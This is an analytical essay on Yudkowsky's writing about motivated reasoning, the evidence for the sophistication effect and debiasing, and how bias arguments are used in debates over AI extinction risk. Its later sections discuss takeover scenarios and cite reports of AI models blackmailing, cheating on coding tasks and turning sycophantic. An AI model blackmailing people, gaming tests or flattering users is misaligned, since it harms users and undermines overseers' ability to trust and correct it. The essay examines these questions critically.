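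This shows that knowledge of a bias can hurt. How often it does is a question about people, and here the essay relies on Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. Yudkowsky lists six findings from their experiments:

1. People rate arguments for their own side as stronger.
2. They spend more effort attacking arguments against it.
3. They choose to read sources that agree with them.
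4. Their attitudes become more extreme after they read a balanced set of arguments.
5. All this is worse among people with strong attitudes.
6. It is also worse among people who know more about politics, because they have more counterarguments at hand.

The sixth is the sophistication effect, and the essay's title depends on it.

### Taber and Lodge's experiments

Taber and Lodge ran two nearly identical experiments, with 126 and 136 politics students at Stony Brook University in New York. Each student did one task about gun control and another about affirmative action. In the first, a screen showed 16 hidden arguments, labelled only by source, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party, and the student chose eight to read. In the second, every student rated the strength of the same eight arguments on an issue, four on each side. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked them to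 be even-handed and said they would have to explain the issue to other students. They measured political sophistication with 17 questions, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto, and compared the top third of students with the bottom third.

The clearest differences were in what students chose to read. For the most knowledgeable third, 70 to 75% of the arguments they chose came from their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, typically read six arguments from the gun lobby or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Knowledgeable students also spent four to seven seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, compared with a second or two longer for students overall. When asked to list their thoughts, they mostly attacked those arguments.

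The ratings are less uniform. The figures below show how strongly a student's initial attitude predicted their ratings, with zero meaning no relation:

| | Bottom third in knowledge | Top third in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.51 |
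| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.48 |

In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable students were as biased about gun control as the most knowledgeable. In the second, the difference between these two groups on gun control was only marginally significant. Each group had about 20 students.

The polarisation results need similar care. After students rated the balanced arguments on affirmative action, the top third's attitudes were about 27% more extreme than before, but the bottom third's had also moved by about 20%. The gap was wider on gun control because the bottom third became more moderate. Polarisation after the reading task is easier to explain, since those students had chosen their own evidence, which was not balanced.

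Taber and Lodge were less sure than Yudkowsky's summary implies that they had shown people to be irrational. They had some sympathy with the view that a carefully formed attitude may deserve more trust than a new argument from a political opponent. They found polarisation hard to reconcile with good reasoning, but concluded that researchers may not be able to determine where reasonable skepticism ends and bias begins.

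### Whether the sophistication effect survives

The best-known later evidence for the effect concerns skill with numbers. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave people a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a 2024 study, has an example of this kind of problem. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, but someone who notices only that 223 is more than 107 could easily conclude that gun control increases crime.

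Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, but not when it didn't. As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning, but it did not increase with numeracy. In emails published on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that "failed to replicate" was misleading because their study had a different design and sample. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, report reproducing the effect among 746 Western Europeans, but without greater polarisation among the most numerate. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19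 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans on any of their pandemic questions.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered Kahan's objection. They used the original numbers and a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original sample, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They also tested four topics besides gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned the other way, with a political bias of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among those above average.

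Numeracy is not political knowledge, so none of this directly refutes Taber and Lodge. But it counts against Yudkowsky's broader claim that having "too much ready ammunition" is a main reason clever people end up stupid. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Bayesian or biased?* (2020) also counts against that claim, because people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the beliefs that the evidence justified.

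A second problem is that people with different prior beliefs should judge evidence differently even if they want only the truth. Suppose two people each give a study a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study is right 90% of the time, and a worthless one is right half the time. One person is 80% sure that a policy works, the other is 80% sure that it doesn't, and the study reports that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the first person should then give the study a 34% chance of being sound, and the second 60%. If both had started 95% sure, the figures would be 22% and 63%. Knowledgeable people often hold firmer beliefs, so they could look more biased without being more biased.

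One such study on each side would leave both people's beliefs unchanged, so this simple case explains biased ratings but not polarisation. If they trust different sources, though, balanced evidence can move their beliefs further apart. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that this may explain some of the American divide over climate change.

Researchers have found ways to separate the two explanations. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people questions on subjects such as crime and immigration, and had them give a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. He then showed them a message that the answer was higher or lower than their figure. Since they considered both equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust its source. They still trusted sources more when the message suited their politics.

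*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) builds on Little's formal treatment of the problem. It relies on the fact that the order in which a rational person learns things should not affect their final beliefs. In the first experiment, people learned which party's politicians backed a ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. The order made no difference. In the second, people had to write an argument for a randomly assigned side. Those who learned their side only after reading the information still moved towards it, with a gap of 7.1 percentage points between the two sides. Learning it beforehand added 4.7 points to the gap. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that being in an argument matters more than what sort of person one is.

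That supports part of Yudkowsky's account. Arguers do seem to distort evidence, but people of all kinds do it once they have a side to defend. The first experiment is weaker evidence that party loyalty is harmless, because it used propositions with no strong party ties. Taber and Lodge had argued that earlier studies failed to find polarisation because they used issues that nobody cared much about.

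### Whether teaching people about bias helps or harms

Motivated reasoners can misuse any knowledge. Someone who has memorised crime statistics, for example, can quote only the convenient ones. So even a solid sophistication effect would not show that learning about bias is especially dangerous, particularly since Taber and Lodge asked their students about Congress and taught them nothing about psychology.

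Yudkowsky needs a separate argument about knowledge of bias, and the anecdotes suggest one. Crime statistics help only in arguments about crime, but a person can accuse anyone of bias, on any subject, without examining what they said. Knowledge of bias is also unusual, however, because it includes an account of how it can be misused. Someone who has learned about motivated skepticism at least has the means to notice it in themselves, which crime statistics don't provide.

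Trials of training to reduce bias are encouraging. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested computer games and instructional videos about several biases. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times, although they offered no personal feedback or practice, which suggests that learning about biases does help. The improvement extended to kinds of problem that the training had not covered.

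Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested whether training reduces confirmation bias when people do not know they are being tested. They gave 290 graduate students one session of a game about the bias, either before or after an unannounced exercise in one of their courses. In the exercise, which is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, students decide whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. Racing looks appealing, but the data show that the engine will almost certainly fail. Students who trained before the exercise were 29% less likely to choose to race and wrote fewer arguments for it.

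The researchers acknowledge in *Rewiring decision making*, an article on PsyPost, that this was one field experiment. It also used only one case, in which the tempting answer was wrong. A student who had merely learned to distrust the tempting answer would also have done well, but might have done badly on a case where racing was right. The students also had no personal stake in the race, so the game may have reduced something closer to positive bias than to motivated bias.

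These trials count against the claim that learning about biases doesn't help. They are weaker evidence on whether it does harm, because an average improvement can include some people who got worse, and Yudkowsky claimed only that knowledge "can" hurt. Testing his claim would require teaching people about overconfidence and then asking them to judge experts they agree with and experts they don't. If he is right, some will become more skeptical only of the experts they disagree with.

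The same experiment could test Yudkowsky's advice to teachers. He tries never to mention overconfidence until he has explained motivated skepticism and sophisticated arguers, and he once spent thirty minutes of a lecture on those warnings. The order is sensible and easy to follow, but it may not prevent misuse, because the man who dismissed Yudkowsky as a sophisticated arguer had learned the idea from such a warning.

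## How the essays are used in arguments about AI

In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky gave a similar warning to people who study threats to humanity. He describes Wason's task and Taber and Lodge's experiments, then imagines a reader objecting that Taber and Lodge found what they expected to find. If that is the reader's response, he writes, "I have actually harmed you", because he has taught the reader another bias to accuse people of.

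In the chapter, Yudkowsky calls the 2-4-6 task a "cold" form of confirmation bias, a usage he rejects in *Positive Bias*. He probably wrote the chapter first, though it came out later. He also says in the chapter that "hot" biases, where people care about the answer, are stronger and harder to change.

Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who reads a paper saying a catastrophe is impossible or manageable is trusting its authors to have checked welcome equations as hard as unwelcome ones. The reader sees only the final paper and can't tell whether they did. He also saw a danger that scientists would stop suggesting risks to humanity if merely suggesting one were enough to shut a project down. He wrote that he did not know how to solve this problem.

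### How a comforting idea survives

Yudkowsky's *Contaminated by Optimism*, also from 2008, discusses a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. People kept giving him reasons why the AI would spare humanity, such as that diverse minds are good for creativity.

He thinks the mistake comes before anyone weighs evidence. People want humanity to live, so survival comes to mind, and they ask whether it could happen. They then look mostly for support, as people do even without an emotional stake. They know too little about such machines to rule much out, so they soon find a plausible reason that humanity could survive, like it, and stop looking.

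The AI would go on to look for a better use of the same resources, such as keeping 20 people and randomly altering their brain states. Even if it did use human ideas, it might keep people in tiny cells and give them electric shocks on unproductive days. A designer who pictures only how a system would succeed makes the same mistake. Every success they imagine fits the design, as 8-10-12 fits the rule "goes up by two", and they never look for cases where the system reaches its goal in a way they would hate.

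Yudkowsky's remedy is to start from the process and work forward without a preferred outcome in mind. A commenter objected that an idea can come from anywhere, and that the mistake is getting attached to it. Yudkowsky's answer is that people drop ideas less often than they expect. In the chapter's example, researchers asked 24 people with two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, these people gave the likelier offer a 66% chance, but 23 of them took it.

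He also gives a rough calculation. If a good outcome takes 10 bits to specify, an unrelated process has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it. A future that people would consider good takes far more than 10 bits, so someone who quickly finds a clever reason to expect such a future should be suspicious of that reason.

The calculation depends on the word "unrelated". Another commenter noted that an AI could share a lot of its origins with us. Yudkowsky replied that a friendly AI would share the shape of our goals because humans had succeeded in giving it that shape. The dispute is over whether humans can do this. If training on human writing supplied seven of the ten bits, for example, three bits would remain and the chance would be 1 in 8.

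Three weeks later, in *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky wrote about people who stop early because they think they already understand. A designer can say that a chess program should make good moves, meaning the ones likely to win. The designer is only consulting their own sense of a good move, even though this feels like progress. They can't build anything until they think of something like a search tree, which works through possible moves and replies. Yudkowsky's test is whether the designer can explain what an AI does, and why anyone should expect it to work, without pointing to humans as an example.

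Later developments in AI have weakened one of Yudkowsky's examples. He mocked people who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. The leading AI systems are now large neural networks, and their developers can't fully explain how they work. Failing Yudkowsky's test was poor evidence that a design wouldn't work, though it may still be a good reason to doubt predictions of how the design will behave.

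### Planning without a second try

The essays recommend asking what one would not expect to see, looking for cases where a plan fails, and noticing when one has stopped searching at a convenient point. People who write about AI on LessWrong now often apply these checks to themselves and each other. One user turned the signs of motivated stopping and continuation into a checklist for spotting bias in other people, which treats opposing a quick test as strong evidence of motivated stopping. Critics have asked Yudkowsky himself what his predictions about AI rule out.

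Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, designed an exercise in finding the flaws in a plan. It uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players normally experiment until something works. Arnold asked people to write a complete plan, give a probability for each step, and then try to solve the level on the first attempt.

Three fairly junior researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, did this separately. Each said that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. Their plans failed. Each tried twice more with a new assumption, again at about 70%, though one of them did go down to 60%, and failed both times. All nine predictions were wrong, which would happen about once in 50,000 times if each had independently had a 70% chance of being right.

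A commenter defended part of the researchers' reasoning. Every level of the game has a solution, so if a level really is impossible without some assumption, the assumption must be true. The researchers' mistake was to think they had ruled out every other way to solve the level. Someone who reasons this way about AI could make the same mistake, and could also be wrong to assume that a solution exists, because nobody has guaranteed one.

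This is weak evidence about AI research. The game is deliberately counterintuitive, two of the three players were new to it, and Arnold had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether other people would have done better. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people did somewhat better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. Looking for failures can also go too far, and some people in the same discussion thought alignment researchers already dismiss useful ideas too quickly.

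Arnold acknowledges that he can't yet point to a result that clearly shows his training helps. He had also become good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found that the skill didn't transfer well to questions he cared about.

The essays' influence is much easier to show than any gain in their readers' accuracy. Nearly a hundred later posts and comments link to *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, including both of the 2008 posts on AI and a 2026 appeal for a movement to pause AI development. A reading group discussed it in May 2026. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Positive Bias* reposted the 2-4-6 essay as part of an organised rereading of the Sequences. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who study these essays make better forecasts about AI than similar people who don't.

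### How biases might add up

Yudkowsky's advice on confirmation bias also applies to the prediction he is now best known for, that superintelligent AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), Seth Herd argues that most people are too confident about AI, whichever side they are on. Herd studied how cognitive biases arise in the brain before moving to alignment research in 2022. He thinks biases that look modest in experiments become large in complicated arguments, because each stage of thinking provides the input for the next.

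Herd expresses each bias as a number that multiplies the odds of the belief a person favours. For a typical thinker, he uses these figures:

| Stage | Own bias | Bias from trusted people | Basis for the "own bias" figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | A guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | Studies of which sources people choose |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Studies in which people rate arguments |
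| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Memory studies with mixed results |

The figures for trusted people are mostly guesses. Herd found few good studies and assumed that the effects were about as large as a person's own biases. The eight numbers multiply to 9, and he guessed that this should be reduced to 6.6 because the biases won't always push in the same direction. A belief that deserves 50% confidence then rises to 86%. For a very careful thinker, he guessed that each bias is about a third as strong, and the belief rises to 58%.

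If we keep only the three figures based on studies and apply the same kind of reduction, the typical thinker ends up at 66%. Even that figure requires a leap, because although people are much more likely to choose a source that agrees with them, this doesn't nearly double the odds of their belief if they allow for having read a one-sided selection. Herd stresses that the numbers are very rough and invites readers to substitute their own.

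His guess for framing could be much too low, judging by an example he gives. Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares published estimates of the risk from AI in 2022. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe: someone builds advanced AI, it gets dangerous levels of power, it has the wrong goals, nobody corrects this, it seeks power, and disaster follows. He multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Soares listed three things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe: the state of the world allows a good outcome, researchers solve the technical problem, and the organisations involved use the AI well. He put the probability of catastrophe above 90%.

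Someone who answered "fifty-fifty" to every item would get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's list and 87.5% from Soares's. The odds differ by a factor of 441, compared with Herd's factor of 1.25. A careful person wouldn't answer so mechanically, and Herd says he can make the two lists agree with his own estimate, but only with some work.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warned that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. He put human extinction in the second category because many different things could cause it. That supports Soares's way of listing the possibilities, but Carlsmith's readers can use the same warning to argue that people overestimate the chance of a catastrophe that requires six things to happen.

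Herd doesn't accuse either Soares or Carlsmith of bias, and his model can't show which of them is wrong. If Soares's 90% were inflated as much as a typical thinker's belief, the corrected figure would be 58%. If Carlsmith's 5% were equally biased in the other direction, the corrected figure would be 26%. Both corrected figures are high enough to take seriously.

### Whether the predictions forbid anything

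*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky's argument about AI as unfalsifiable, the same criticism he had made of phlogiston. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. Their paper responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

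Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence first, and instead ask for testable predictions about weaker systems. They write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think Yudkowsky and Soares explain this away after the fact, as someone might insist that a colleague's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office.

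Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that language models are "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives. A company trains a chatbot "over and over and over" until it says it is friendly, so hearing it say so reveals little, and many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their theory, unlike the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice", predicts behaviour such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update.

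Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a friendly chatbot is a poor test of their theory. Both sides expect companies to produce one, so it resembles a "Yes" to 8-10-12. But if blackmail counts in favour of their theory, its absence has to count against it. Suppose the theory starts with a 50% probability, and that blackmail turns up in testing 30% of the time if the theory is true and 10% if it is false. Seeing blackmail raises the theory's probability to 75%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 44%. They can therefore treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss good behaviour entirely.

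Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is distinctly human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better. But their theory has a similar weakness. Humans blackmail and cheat, but they also refuse to, so "human drives" could explain almost anything a chatbot does.

When Barnett made a similar complaint in a forum discussion, a defender of the pessimists replied that a prediction is unfalsifiable only relative to some rival. He compared the pessimists to people who say that a fire will grow and kill a dog. Those people have made many predictions that could count against anyone who expects the fire to go out, but none that could count against someone who expects the fire to grow and the dog to live. That person hasn't made any that could count against them either. Another participant objected that a theory on which the sky could be green or not green rules out nothing, whatever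 its rivals predict.

The prediction of doom does rule out a world in which people live alongside a superintelligence built with today's methods. People could eventually learn that the prediction is false, but nobody would survive to see it confirmed, so the useful predictions are about what happens before then.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Barnett and colleagues about how much early results can show. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill us, and that the ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between these two kinds of AI. They expect a long period in which AIs are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and they think people will find and fix problems during that time. Both sides could predict how often a fix that works on one model will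 fail on a more capable successor. A higher failure rate would favour Yudkowsky and Soares.

### The same charges against optimists

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. But these successes are all positive tests. The theory that patching keeps AI safe predicts them, and so does the theory that patching works until an AI can resist it. Someone could collect such successes for years without learning which theory is right, just as Wason's subjects kept testing sequences that rose by two without learning the real rule. The danger of testing the difference directly is a good excuse for not doing it, but it doesn't make the easy tests more informative.

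An optimist who won't support precautions until an AI has caused a disaster also fits Yudkowsky's description of motivated continuation well, because that evidence would come only with great harm and may arrive too late to use. Barnett and colleagues explicitly don't ask for such evidence, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

AI companies have obvious reasons to stop looking for problems once a model seems safe enough to sell. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* describes some less obvious ones. Developers might keep working on a powerful design that is hard to align instead of switching to a safer one. They might also come to trust a system just by working with it, since a meta-analysis of 208 experiments found people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. And people generally think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to their peers. These effects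 are plausible, but the evidence comes from general psychology, not from studies of AI developers. Checking whether a particular company released a model with quick, cheap safety tests still undone would be more informative about that company.

Häggström (2024) asks whether too much optimism does more harm than too much pessimism. Excessive optimism could lead decision-makers to rush ahead with unsafe technology, while the extra caution that pessimism brings is less obviously catastrophic. But a very bleak message could also make researchers and the public give up, a worry he connects with Yudkowsky's gloomy essays of 2022. The answer could justify acting more cautiously than one's best estimate suggests, but it wouldn't be a reason to change the estimate.

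### Whether accusing someone of bias settles anything

After the Mechanize essay appeared, users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed its authors' motives. One replied that the same argument applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they work for an institute that depends on donors who fear AI. Both sides have something to lose by changing their minds, but that isn't evidence about what an AI will do.

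A better exchange took place in the comments on *Contaminated by Optimism* in 2008. Yudkowsky had said he wanted AI to be powerful enough to stop death, and a commenter asked whether he was allowing for the effect of that hope on his reasoning. One reply was that nobody can argue "I wish fast takeoff to be possible, therefore it is not". (A fast takeoff is a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) The commenter agreed, but said someone with that wish should be less impressed by how many supporting ideas they can think of.

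A charge of bias can show little more than that someone would have found, say, ten arguments for a conclusion whether or not it was true. In that case, their finding ten is no evidence for the conclusion, although any one of the arguments may still be sound. The charge matters most when we can't check the arguments and have to rely on someone's judgement. It adds very little when we can check them, as with the assumption that a process is unrelated to human values.

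Once Herd began to see bias as a main cause of disagreement about AI, he no longer had to think of the people he disagreed with as stupid or malicious, so he liked them more. He also became less confident in many of his own beliefs, which he found less pleasant.
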